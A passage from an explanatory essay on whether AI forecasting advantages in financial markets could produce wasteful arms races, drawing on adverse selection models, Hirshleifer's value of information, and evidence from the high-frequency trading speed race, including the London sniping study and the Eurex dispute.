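# Private AI forecasting advantages and the risk of wasteful arms races in financial markets

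## How traders profit from knowing first or knowing better

In financial markets, a forecasting advantage is the ability to predict prices or events more accurately than other traders from the same public information. Firms have long paid for analysts, data and computers to gain one. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make these advantages larger. They may also be hard for rivals to match if only one or a few firms can use the best system ("exclusive access").

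Economists have doubted for more than fifty years that this kind of spending does much good for anyone except the trader. They fear that firms spend heavily to keep up with one another, profit at other investors' expense, and leave the rest of the economy little better off. Critics already make this complaint about electronic trading firms, which compete to react to news a fraction of a second before their rivals. Whether it would also apply to forecasting depends on how traders profit from better information and who is on the other side of the trade.

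### The order book and the spread

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists standing offers to buy and sell, which the exchange matches one at a time as new orders arrive. A trader who posts a limit order commits to buy or sell up to some quantity at a stated price or better, and the offer stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry accepts an offer already in the book. The highest standing offer to buy is the bid, the lowest standing offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread.

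Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell and hope to earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker bids $99 for a share and asks $101. An investor who needs cash sells one share at $99. A minute later another investor buys it at $101, and the market maker has made $2. If the share was worth about $100, each investor paid about a dollar to trade immediately.

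Now suppose the seller knows that the share will turn out to be worth $90, while other traders think $90 and $110 are equally likely. The market maker has paid $99 for a $90 share and loses $9. This is adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers by dealing with someone who knows more. The market maker cannot avoid it by turning better-informed customers away, because their orders look like everyone else's.

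A market maker can cover its losses to informed traders by charging every customer. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, proved that adverse selection alone is enough to create a spread, even when the market maker has no costs and competition has reduced its expected profit to zero. The $99 and $101 quotes meet that zero-profit condition if one customer in ten is informed. Out of a hundred customers, ten know the true value and make $9 each, or $90 in all. The other ninety lose $1 each on average, which is also $90. The market maker breaks even, and the informed traders' profit comes from the other customers, who are unaware of it.

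If twenty of the hundred are informed, the break-even quotes move out to $98 and $102, and each uninformed customer pays $2. In this simple case, the spread equals the informed share of customers times the gap between the two possible values. Real market makers do not break even exactly, and they will absorb some losses before they adjust their quotes, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. *Components of the bid/ask spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) describes the same pass-through from informed traders to uninformed ones. Glosten and Milgrom found that when informed traders are too numerous, or know too much, relative to how badly the others need to trade, no pair of quotes lets the market maker break even and trading stops.

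### Three ways of being ahead

A trader can be better informed in three ways. The first is to react sooner to public news. For example, when a central bank changes its interest rate, everyone can read the announcement, but the fastest trader can accept a market maker's old quote before the market maker withdraws it. The second is to know something that isn't public. The third is to interpret public records better than other traders do.

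*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) illustrates the last two with a pair of investors. One visits a supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong, a fact nobody has published. The other uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit and move the same share price, but only the first has added an observation that was not already public.

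AI forecasting mainly helps traders interpret information better, rather than get it sooner. In Shimao's model, every trader sees the same past prices, company payouts and economic indicators, but a more capable AI system extracts more information from them. In practice, the two advantages can overlap, because a firm can feed its private data into a model, and a model that can analyze a long report in a second also lets the firm act sooner.

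The market maker loses the same $9 whether the customer knows first or knows better. Glosten and Milgrom noted that their informed traders need not be insiders and might just be "particularly skillful in processing public information". The two advantages differ in how long they last. A lead in reaction time is over almost at once, whereas a better forecast of next month's harvest or next quarter's earnings can stay ahead of the market for weeks, which leaves time, at least in principle, for somebody to do something useful with the forecast.

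### Foreknowledge and discovery

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971), the classic paper on this subject, argues that someone who learns something first can profit by trading on it, whether or not society benefits. This pushes firms toward spending too much on new knowledge. The usual view at the time was that they spend too little, because an inventor captures only part of the benefit and imitators get the rest.

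He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what will become known anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Its only advantage is extra time to act, since everyone will see the weather when it arrives. Discovery is learning what would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy or the millionth digit of pi.

Most of what traders forecast is foreknowledge in this sense, because the company will publish its earnings and the central bank will announce its rate anyway. An AI system might spot an accounting fraud that no auditor would ever have found, but such exceptions are a small part of what traders forecast.

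In Hirshleifer's model, many identical people each have 100 units of corn, the only good. Next year each will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 units if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. In equilibrium, a claim to one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

Suppose one person learns privately that the good state is coming. Their 80 bad-state claims are now worthless, but they still sell for 40 units of present corn because nobody else knows. That buys 133 more good-state claims, so the person will eat 333 units next year instead of 200. Someone who learns that the bad state is coming can make the opposite trade and eat 200 units instead of 80. Going by Hirshleifer's utility figures, the prospect of such information is worth as much to its owner as having 40%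 more corn at both dates, whatever the harvest. If the owner can also speculate, by putting all their wealth into the right claims and selling some after the news comes out, the prospect is worth as much as having nearly twice the original corn at both dates.

Then suppose an outsider offers to tell the whole community at once. Prices jump as soon as people hear, nobody can find a partner for a profitable trade, and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. Hirshleifer asked how much the community should pay for the announcement and answered, "None at all!" The private value of the information (what it earns for the person who has it) is large, but its social value (what it adds to total output or welfare, leaving out transfers between people) is zero. Any real resources people spend getting it are therefore a loss.

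This result assumes that nobody can produce anything, an assumption Hirshleifer then relaxed. He let each person invest one unit of present corn for a return of 2.5 units in one state or the other. At the original prices, everyone invests for the bad state, where corn is more expensive. Public foreknowledge now has social value, because if the community hears that the good state is coming, everyone switches and each person gains 2.5 units they would otherwise have missed.

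Foreknowledge still has no social value as long as it stays private. The one person who knows that the good state is coming keeps investing for the bad one, because claims that pay only in the bad state still sell for a good price, even though they will turn out to be worthless. I think this odd result is the most important one in the article for anyone judging forecasting firms.

 Knowing better does not by itself lead anyone to produce anything better.

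This can change because the owner of a forecast often wants the news to get out. A speculator who has bought the right claims profits only when prices come to reflect the forecast, and so has a reason to publicize it. If the news reaches producers before they commit themselves, they can act on it. In an early draft, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), Hirshleifer suspected that markets put too much effort into finding things out and too little into telling other people. By 1971 he was more agnostic, and concluded that there may or may not be overspending on information once production is taken into account.

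He did add that disagreement is one reason to expect it. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse would share the cost. Trading firms that each believe they have the best model are in a similar position.

### A crop failure, one day early

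Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel today. Tomorrow the government will announce that a crop has failed, and the price will go to $6. One trader's AI system predicts this today from public weather records, at a cost of $300,000. The trader buys contracts for a million bushels at $5, sells them tomorrow at $6, and earns $1 million before costs.

The people who sold at $5 pay for this. They might include a farm cooperative fixing its price in advance, a pension fund, and some market makers, who will try to recover their losses by widening their spreads. Some of the sellers would have sold today anyway, in which case the loser is the buyer who would otherwise have made the gain. Either way, $1 million moves between traders without creating new wealth.

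Outside the market, almost nothing changes. There is the same amount of grain whether or not anyone knows the crop has failed. Mills might start economizing a day sooner, but one day's savings would be worth little. So the trader gains $700,000 and society loses $300,000.

But suppose that today is the last day on which farmers can sow a replacement crop. If the trader's buying pushes up the price enough to alert them, or the trader buys first and then publishes the forecast, they can replant in time. The result then depends on what replanting is worth after seed and labour:

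| Case | Trader, after costs | Other traders | Farmers | Society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Farmers cannot replant, or hear too late | +$700,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$300,000 |
| Farmers replant, gaining $200,000 | +$700,000 | −$1,000,000 | +$200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Farmers replant, gaining $2 million | +$700,000 | −$1,000,000 | +$2,000,000 | +$1,700,000 |

The trader earns $1 million in every case, so a large trading profit does not show whether a forecast was useful. In the last case, the forecast would have been worth buying even for $1.5 million, but no trader would pay that much to earn $1 million. Private spending on forecasts can therefore be too low as well as too high.

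Economists have not settled which is more common. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that policy proposals for asset markets range from subsidizing information gathering to taxing trades, and that their effects on welfare remain "largely unexplored".

### When competition becomes a wasteful arms race

When two firms compete for the same profit, both can end up worse off by upgrading their systems. Suppose they split the $1 million evenly with their existing systems, and a better system costs $300,000. If only one firm upgrades, it takes the whole $1 million and clears $700,000, while its rival gets nothing. If both upgrade, they split the $1 million again and clear $200,000 each, compared with $500,000 each if neither had upgraded. But each firm does better by upgrading whatever the other does, so both upgrade.

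*Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) analyses this kind of prisoner's dilemma among firms that hire experts to value complicated securities. The paper compares it to a divorce in which each side hires an expensive lawyer and the two lawyers cancel each other out. In the model, expertise gives a firm a bargaining advantage, rivals neutralize that advantage by investing too, and the expertise makes trade liable to break down when uncertainty jumps. The model assumes that expertise has no social value of its own, so it explains why firms would keep spending on useless expertise but doesn't establish whether any particular kind is useless.

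Competition in forecasting is an arms race if a firm earns more by spending more while its rivals' spending stays the same, and if most of that gain disappears when the rivals spend more too. The breakdown of trade is better treated as a possible harm from a race than as part of the definition, since firms can waste a great deal of money without freezing a market.

An arms race is wasteful if the additional spending exceeds what it adds to output or welfare. Transfers between traders count as neither a cost nor a benefit. Trades that people give up because spreads have widened count as a loss. An increase in spending is therefore wasteful when B − L < C, where C is the increase across all firms, B is the benefit from better decisions and easier trading, and L is the value of the lost trades.

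The race can be worthwhile overall even if the second firm's spending is wasteful. If upgraded forecasts let farmers save $2 million of crops, the two firms' combined $600,000 is well spent. But one upgraded system might have been enough to warn the farmers, in which case the second $300,000 only bought half of the prize.

Firms have no reason to limit their investment to the level that is best for society, because part of the cost falls on other people. Biais, Foucault and Moinas make this argument in *Equilibrium Fast Trading* about high-speed market connections, which help investors find good quotes but also expose slower traders to adverse selection. Firms ignore the harm to slower traders when they decide how much to invest, so they invest too much. In a working-paper version, Biais and colleagues add that investment can come in waves, with institutions buying the technology just to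 keep up with the others.

Spending on forecasts can be wasteful even without an arms race. A firm with exclusive access to the best forecasting system has nobody to keep up with, but it can still spend $300,000 to learn about a crop failure one day before everyone else.

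## The race for speed in trading and what it costs

In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cost roughly $300 million. Older cables followed railway tracks and went around mountains, but Spread dug a nearly straight trench and cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds. Within a few years, firms using microwave towers had cut the round trip to about 8 milliseconds, because signals travel faster through air than through glass.

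Budish, Cramton and Shim begin *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) with this cable. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, paid to use it so that they could see public prices slightly earlier. Speed is much easier to study than forecasting skill because exchanges timestamp every message, while outsiders rarely see how good a firm's forecasts are.

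### Two prices for one index

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" compares two products that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is an exchange-traded fund, in effect a share in a basket of the 500 stocks, that trades in and around New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a day, or even a minute, but not over very short intervals. In 2011 the correlation between their price changes was about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond. Even light needs about four milliseconds to travel between the two cities. When the price jumps in Chicago, the quotes in New York are briefly out of date, and a firm that reaches them first can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one.

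The median gap of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per gap stayed close to 0.08 index points throughout, or about $4 per futures contract, even though competition usually reduces such profits. Gaps averaged about 800 a day over the whole period and were more common when markets were volatile, as in the 2008 financial crisis. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one type of trade was worth around $75 million a year.

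Competition raised the speed a firm needed to win, but the profit per gap stayed about the same. That profit depends on how far the price jumps and how wide the quotes are. A faster firm changes neither, so it collects the same $4 sooner.

### One cancellation against five orders

This kind of profit is called latency arbitrage, and a firm makes it by reacting to public news a fraction of a second before others can change their quotes. Budish and colleagues built a model in which it is the only way to profit at other traders' expense. In the model, everyone can read a share's value from a public signal, as a trader in New York can read the value of the fund from the Chicago future, and nobody has inside information or a better forecast. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, adverse selection comes only from customers who know more, so under that account there would be no reason for a bid-ask spread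 here.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and six trading firms have paid for the fastest equipment. One acts as market maker, bidding $99.99 and asking $100.01, while the other five watch for news. Ordinary investors occasionally buy or sell for their own reasons and pay the market maker half the spread, or one cent a share.

Then good news raises the share's value to $100.10. All six firms see the news at the same instant. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $100.01, and the other five send orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and because the firms have identical equipment, chance decides whose message comes first. The market maker cancels in time one time in six. Otherwise, a rival buys at $100.01 and the market maker loses nine cents a share. Traders call this sniping. Being as fast as its rivals doesn't protect the market maker,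 because any of their five orders could arrive before its cancellation.

How wide must the spread be to make up for this? Let m be the number of investors who trade in a day and h the half-spread that each pays. Suppose news arrives k times a day and moves the value by j each time. A successful sniper gains j − h, so the total prize from sniping is S = k(j − h) per day. With N fast firms:

- a sniper wins one race in N, and earns S/N;
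- the market maker collects mh from investors and loses S(N − 1)/N to snipers.

Any of these firms could switch from one role to the other, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. Setting mh − S(N − 1)/N equal to S/N gives mh = S, which means that the revenue from the spread equals the whole sniping prize. Each firm then earns S/N before it pays for its equipment. If speed costs c per firm per day, more firms join until S/N has fallen to c. Putting the two conditions together:

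mh = S = Nc

Investors pay an amount equal to the sniping prize, and the firms spend all of it on speed. In the full model, jumps vary in size and only those larger than the half-spread set off a race. S therefore becomes an expected value, but the equation has the same form.

With numbers, suppose that 900 investors a day trade 1,000 shares each, and that news moves the price by ten cents 100 times a day. A half-spread of one cent balances the books. Investors pay 900 × $10 = $9,000, and sniping is worth 100 × $90 = $9,000. If speed costs $1,500 a day, there is room for six firms:

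| | From investors | From sniping | Cost of speed | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Market maker | +$9,000 | −$7,500 | −$1,500 | $0 |
| Each of the five snipers | $0 | +$1,500 | −$1,500 | $0 |
| All six firms | +$9,000 | $0 | −$9,000 | $0 |

The market maker passes its losses on to ordinary investors, just as it does when its customers are better informed. The firms gain nothing from their spending, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so none of them can slow down alone.

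Cheaper or faster technology does not help either. If the cost of speed falls to $750 a day, six more firms join, and the twelve together still spend $9,000 a day. If every firm gets equipment that is ten times faster, the same races take place in a tenth of the time for the same prize. The formula for S does not include speed, which fits the pattern in the S&P 500 data.

Sniping hurts large investors most. A market maker who offers 2,000 shares instead of 1,000 can lose on all 2,000 whenever news arrives, but only some customers want that many. If 100 of the 900 customers do, the market maker needs a half-spread of five cents on the second thousand shares to break even on them. Sniping therefore makes markets thinner as well as more expensive to trade in.

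Budish and colleagues attribute the race for speed to the rule that exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time. They propose replacing it with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at one price, so that firms compete on price instead of speed.

### Counting the losers in London

The $75 million estimate covers one trade between two products. Measuring the sniping prize for a whole market is harder, because ordinary exchange data include successful orders but not those that arrive too late. A researcher can see that somebody bought at an old price, but not whether anyone else tried to.

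Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the missing messages for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to collect all messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies to snipers who arrived after the quote was gone and to market makers who tried to cancel too late.

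The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the loser could not have been responding to the winner. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced only one or two a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange second but got ahead because of small random delays in the exchange's computers, so the model's assumption that chance decides the winner is fairly realistic.

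Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2. Roughly one in five showed a loss after one second, so sniping is a little riskier in practice than in the model.

The same six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses in them. They did about 80% of the trading at outdated prices but had posted only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit. Most commonly, one of the four most aggressive firms traded against an outdated quote from a participant outside the top six. Those slower participants rarely tried to cancel their quotes in time.

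In the original model, only fast firms post quotes. Aquilina and colleagues also considered the case where a slow firm posts them. The slow firm loses every race, so it breaks even only if its revenue from the spread covers the entire sniping prize. This is the same condition as before, mh = S, so investors pay the same spread.

### Half a basis point

Profits from the races came to about £132,000 a day across the shares of the 350 companies. Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax on trading and express it in basis points (hundredths of one percent). The profits equal 0.42 basis points of all trading in these shares, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. As a share of only the trading outside races, they equal 0.53 basis points, or 53p. The second figure is closer to the theory, in which the people trading outside the races pay for them.

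Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's January 2020 version already contained both numbers, so neither is a later revision of the other. The abstract of the 2021 version rounds to "roughly 0.5", while NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), quotes only 0.53 and describes it simply as a ratio to trading volume.

Investors paid an average half-spread of a little over 3 basis points to trade outside races, so eliminating the half a basis point lost to latency arbitrage would save about 17% of that cost. Races also accounted for about 31% of price impact, the amount by which prices move against market makers after they trade. The other 69% came from trades outside races, including those of customers who knew something the market maker did not. Trades based on a better forecast would normally fall outside races too.

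For the UK as a whole, the authors put the prize at around £60 million a year. Scaling up by trading volume gave $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018, and about $7 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile. These totals depend heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Tax on all trading | Saving in liquidity cost | Worldwide prize, 2018 |
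|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 microseconds | 0.20 basis points | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate (about 200 on average) | 0.42 basis points | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 0.74 basis points | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are also based on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. American share trading is spread over many more venues, which gives snipers more old quotes to hit. The figures also leave out currencies, government bonds and futures, including the Chicago contracts that Spread Networks built its cable for.

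The prize is five billion dollars a year, but the amount wasted could be quite different. The model predicts that firms will spend the whole prize on speed if new firms can join freely. But six firms win most of the races, so some of the money is probably profit, which is a transfer from investors rather than waste. Part of the spending is also a transfer, since firms pay exchanges for faster connections and data feeds that may cost the exchanges much less to provide.

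Society does lose the equipment and people used in the race. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, transatlantic cables, custom chips and rooftops next to exchanges, but suggest that skilled staff may matter most. Virtu, one of the few high-speed trading firms to publish its accounts, spent an average of about $445,000 per employee on pay in 2018. Many of these people could presumably have done something more useful. Society also loses the value of the trades that investors give up because spreads are wider, which the figure of £2 per race does not include.

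### The defence of fast trading

Fast trading has defenders even among the investors who supposedly pay for it. Joe Brennan, then head of equity investing at the fund manager Vanguard, argued in Financial Advisor's *Citadel fund said to quadruple with high frequency trades* that most high-frequency firms "play within the rules" and "knit together" a market split among many venues. He said they lower trading costs for many participants by keeping prices in line across those venues.

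There is good evidence that automation made trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. The exchange switched stocks over in stages, which let them compare stocks that had switched with those that had not. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

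Others credit fast traders with making prices more accurate. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* that these traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. The traders' activity predicted prices a few seconds ahead.

Budish and his co-authors accept that computers have improved markets but object to the race for speed, which they regard as a separate matter. A computer can post quotes more cheaply than a person on a trading floor, and it doesn't need to be five microseconds faster than another computer to do so. Aquilina and colleagues provide some support for this view, pointing out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their speed in milliseconds. In London, two of the six leading firms posted a good many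 quotes while the other four mostly sniped, so useful quoting is at least partly separable from harmful sniping.

The race from 2005 to 2011 helped the New York price catch up with Chicago 90 milliseconds sooner. It is hard to think of any decision outside the market that could depend on this gain in accuracy. In Hirshleifer's terms, it is foreknowledge with almost no time left to use it. Accuracy is a stronger defence of the earlier stages of automation, when adjustment times fell from minutes to seconds, and it would be stronger still for a forecast that arrives weeks ahead.

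Bad weather has provided a more direct test. Rain and snow disrupt the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which temporarily removes the fastest firms' advantage while everyone continues to trade by cable. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that adverse selection and trading costs both fell during these disruptions. Because markets remained fully automated, this is strong evidence that the fastest firms' advantage of a few milliseconds does investors more harm than good.

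The harm to any one person is small. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about it when saving for retirement. But they add that the firms that share billions of dollars a year have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

### Nanoseconds at Eurex

Ten years after the London data, trading firms compete over nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. The most public dispute is at Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange, over orders that firms begin to send before they know whether they want to trade.

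The permitted form of this is called speculative triggering. A firm starts transmitting an order while the latest market data are still coming in, then abandons it before it is complete if the rest of the data turn out to be uninteresting, according to Global Trading's *The need for speed*. Eurex allows this within limits, including a cap of 30,000 messages a second on each connection.

Mosaic Finance, a small Parisian trading firm, alleges that some rivals went much further by sending a continuous stream of malformed fragments, millions a second, each resembling the opening of a message. Mosaic says that when useful news arrived, these rivals could attach an order to a fragment already on its way. This gained them 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre and about a millionth of what Spread's cable saved. The fragments escaped the cap, according to Mosaic, because Eurex's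 monitoring counted only complete message units.

Mosaic tried the technique over ten sessions in 2024. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, its chance of being first to trade in futures on the DAX, Germany's main share index, rose from 7% to 28%. Mosaic extrapolated from this to a revenue shortfall of €75 million a year. Ten sessions is a small sample, and Mosaic has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Even so, the jump is what one would expect in a winner-take-all race. Mosaic could not keep this gain if all its rivals used the technique too, since only one firm can be first.

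Eurex denies that anyone broke its rules. It says the bytes before a message unit do not count toward the cap, and that the technique accounts for only "a minor share of overall traded volumes". In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden held that Mosaic had no standing to make the exchange's supervisor step in, so it did not decide who was right. Mosaic then complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority.

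The exchange may also gain from the race. A connection for sending orders to Eurex costs €72,000 a year, according to *Déjà Queue*, a note by the financial consultancy Celent, and Mosaic says the technique takes three times as many connections as usual. If so, each firm that adopts it pays the exchange another €144,000 a year for every connection it would otherwise have needed.

Eurex later announced that from 20 April 2026 it would apply the cap to all packets its equipment detected, including irregular ones. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* considered this effectively a ban, but Eurex said it was only improving its monitoring. By contrast, the New York Stock Exchange, Hong Kong's exchange and the American exchange operator Cboe moved to clarify that they forbid the technique. Global Trading reported in March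 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had suspended Cboe's rule after a group of trading firms objected.

Firms also still compete over location. The London Stock Exchange's owner moved its main data centre to a building near Canary Wharf in 2023 and put a radio on the roof to carry orders to and from other exchanges. Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* (2025) describes the fight over that roof as one of the industry's fiercest. Firms compete for technology and talent as well. Caixin's *高频交易“窃密”风暴 因何牵出量化巨头中国市场之战* (2026) describes an American criminal case over trade secrets that exposed this contest among the largest firms, with the Chinese market at stake.

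Traders can also race to act on new kinds of public news. In July 2026 Techdirt reported that Trump Media, which runs Truth Social, planned to sell a feed of posts from the network's ten most influential accounts, including President Trump's. Subscribers would receive the posts significantly faster than they would through ordinary notifications. A market maker who doesn't subscribe risks being sniped by firms that do. If they all subscribe, none has an advantage over the others, and the cost of the subscriptions widens the spread.

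## The view that racing for better forecasts would be waste

On this view, AI forecasting would repeat the speed race because much of what a trader earns from a forecast comes from other traders. The profit depends on how far the trader is ahead of rivals, so a forecast that everyone else can match earns nothing. A firm that stops improving while the others continue will fall behind, so they all keep going, and spending rises while their relative positions stay the same.

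The claim that trading profits are mostly transfers is strongest over short periods. In the wheat example, one day's notice was worth little outside the market, but farmers with time to replant could gain more than the trader did. Market makers can also use forecasts to lose less to informed customers, which lets them offer narrower spreads and helps ordinary investors.

Firms have to beat their rivals to profit when they are all trying to predict the same thing. Once every firm's model predicts that the crop will fail, wheat already costs $6 and there is nothing left to earn. But a firm that finds something nobody else is predicting doesn't need to beat anyone. If one firm forecasts wheat and another forecasts freight rates, neither takes much profit from the other.

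A firm that stops upgrading will lose business to those that continue, but it can also leave the race. Index fund investors have already declined to compete, and a trading firm can move to a market where it still has an edge. If enough firms leave, a few large winners will remain, and they may spend less.

Whether the money is wasted depends most on the assumption that firms' relative positions stay the same, which is also the least certain assumption. If one firm's system pulls ahead and stays ahead, that firm at least has gained something lasting from its spending, and the complaint is then about who ends up with the money. Waste on the scale of the speed race requires closely matched rivals that keep catching up with one another.

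### How much of the prize firms spend

Economists often use a simple contest, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, to work out how much rivals will spend on a prize. Suppose N equal firms compete for trading profits worth V, and each firm's share of the profits equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, it earns

Vx/X − x

One more dollar raises the firm's share by (X − x)/X². The firm keeps spending until that extra share is worth exactly a dollar, so V(X − x)/X² = 1. Since the firms are equal, X = Nx. Each firm therefore spends V(N − 1)/N², and together they spend

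X = V(N − 1)/N

With a prize of 100, two firms spend 25 each, or half of the prize in total. Ten firms spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Each of the ten collects 10 and has 1 left after subtracting what it spent.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would be better off if both spent less, but neither gains by cutting back alone. In equilibrium, the last dollar each firm spends earns it one dollar, all of it taken from its rival.

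So far the prize has been a pure transfer. Now suppose that the forecasts also create new value, for example by helping mills and farmers avoid mistakes, and that the prize is still 100. Firms do not care where their profits come from, so they spend the same as before. Society's gain or loss is the new value minus the spending:

| New value created | Two firms, spending 50 | Ten firms, spending 90 |
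|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −50 | −90 |
| 25 | −25 | −65 |
| 50 | 0 | −40 |
| 90 | +40 | 0 |
| 200 | +150 | +110 |

The outcome in the bottom row is possible because other people can gain more from a forecast than traders earn, as the farmers did when they replanted in time. The race breaks even when the new value it creates equals (N − 1)/N of the prize, so a race with more competitors has to create more value to be worthwhile.

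These figures understate the race's waste if a single system costing 5 would have been enough to warn the farmers. Two firms that spend 50 between them would then have wasted 45.

### Experts who cancel each other out

Glode and colleagues explain why a firm might pay for expertise it never uses. In their model, two firms bargain directly with each other, as firms do in the markets for many bonds, currencies and complex derivatives.

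Suppose a security is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. The seller values it at that amount. The buyer has a customer waiting and values it at $8 more, so a sale creates $8 of value. The buyer names a price, which the seller can only accept or refuse. If neither knows which value is correct, the buyer offers $100, the seller accepts, and the buyer keeps the whole $8.

Now suppose the seller has analysts who are right 60% of the time. The security is worth $102 on average when they are optimistic and $98 when they are pessimistic. If the buyer offers $98, the seller accepts only half the time and the buyer gains $4 on average. If the buyer offers $102, the seller always accepts and the buyer gains $6 on average, so the buyer offers $102. The analysts have earned the seller $2, even though the seller accepts the offer regardless of their forecast.

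Better analysts earn the seller more until their accuracy reaches 70%. At that level, the buyer has to offer $104 to be sure of a sale, which leaves the buyer $4, the same as the average gain from a low offer. If the analysts were any better, the buyer would switch to the low offer, half the sales would fail, and the seller would gain nothing. So firms invest in expertise until they reach 70% accuracy, provided it is cheap enough.

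Each firm buys half the time and sells the other half. If only one has experts, it averages $6 a trade and the other averages $2. If both have experts, each averages $4, the same as if neither had any, but they still have to pay the experts.

The damage grows when uncertainty jumps. If the possible values move apart to $85 and $115, the buyer would need to offer $106 to be sure of a sale, so it prefers a low offer. Half of the sales now fail, which destroys $4 of value per trade on average. Firms can foresee this and still hire the experts, because better prices in ordinary times outweigh occasional breakdowns in trade. Under Glode and colleagues' illustrative costs, firms will tolerate about a 15% chance of a jump this large.

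The conclusion that the race is wasteful depends on the assumption that expertise has no social value. Here, that means a sale creates $8 whatever the experts know. Glode and colleagues accept that real experts can match buyers with sellers, spread risk, and improve the prices that guide investment. In an extension where expertise also brings in other income, firms acquire at least as much expertise and trade breaks down at least as often. But some of that income might come from useful services, so the extension doesn't establish that society still loses overall.

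A secret forecasting system fits this model badly. The buyer pays $102 because they know the seller has analysts. Rivals who don't know about a system make no such concession to its owner. Traders on an exchange also often don't know who they are dealing with, so the owner has to trade on the forecasts to profit from them.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) models firms that hire from a limited supply of workers, either as bankers, who help create value, or as traders, who help the firm take a larger share of it. Firms bid defensively for future traders, who end up earning more than bankers. Competition for AI researchers could work the same way. Their high pay would be a transfer, and the loss to society would be what they could have produced in other jobs.

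### Running to stay in place

Two papers from 2026 apply the arms-race argument directly to AI. Both refer to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) model investment firms that choose between AI and human analysts. Each AI system forecasts more accurately than a human, but systems that learn from similar data make similar trades, so each pattern they find becomes less profitable as more firms adopt AI. Firms keep adopting it until the last adopter barely covers its costs. That firm doesn't go back to human analysts, partly because its managers fear that breaking with the rest of the industry would damage their reputations.

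Two features of the model produce too much investment. One is this concern for reputation. The other is that similar systems tend to sell at the same time in a crisis, and no firm pays for the risk it creates for others. Much of the result depends on the concern for reputation, since Meng and Chen can show that a Red Queen equilibrium exists only if that concern is strong enough. A strong concern for reputation is a reasonable assumption for fund managers who answer to outside clients, but less so for trading firms that invest their owners' money.

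Meng and Chen also claim that, in equilibrium, AI firms as a group earn nothing from AI after costs. This does not follow from their assumptions. Their firms have different costs, so if the last firm to adopt AI breaks even, those with lower costs still make money. Even if every firm broke even, that wouldn't prove waste, because competition can also eliminate profits in useful businesses such as bakeries.

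Their evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Their finding that investors' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024 comes from a simulation they tuned to resemble regulatory filings. They acknowledge that it doesn't establish that AI caused profits to decline.

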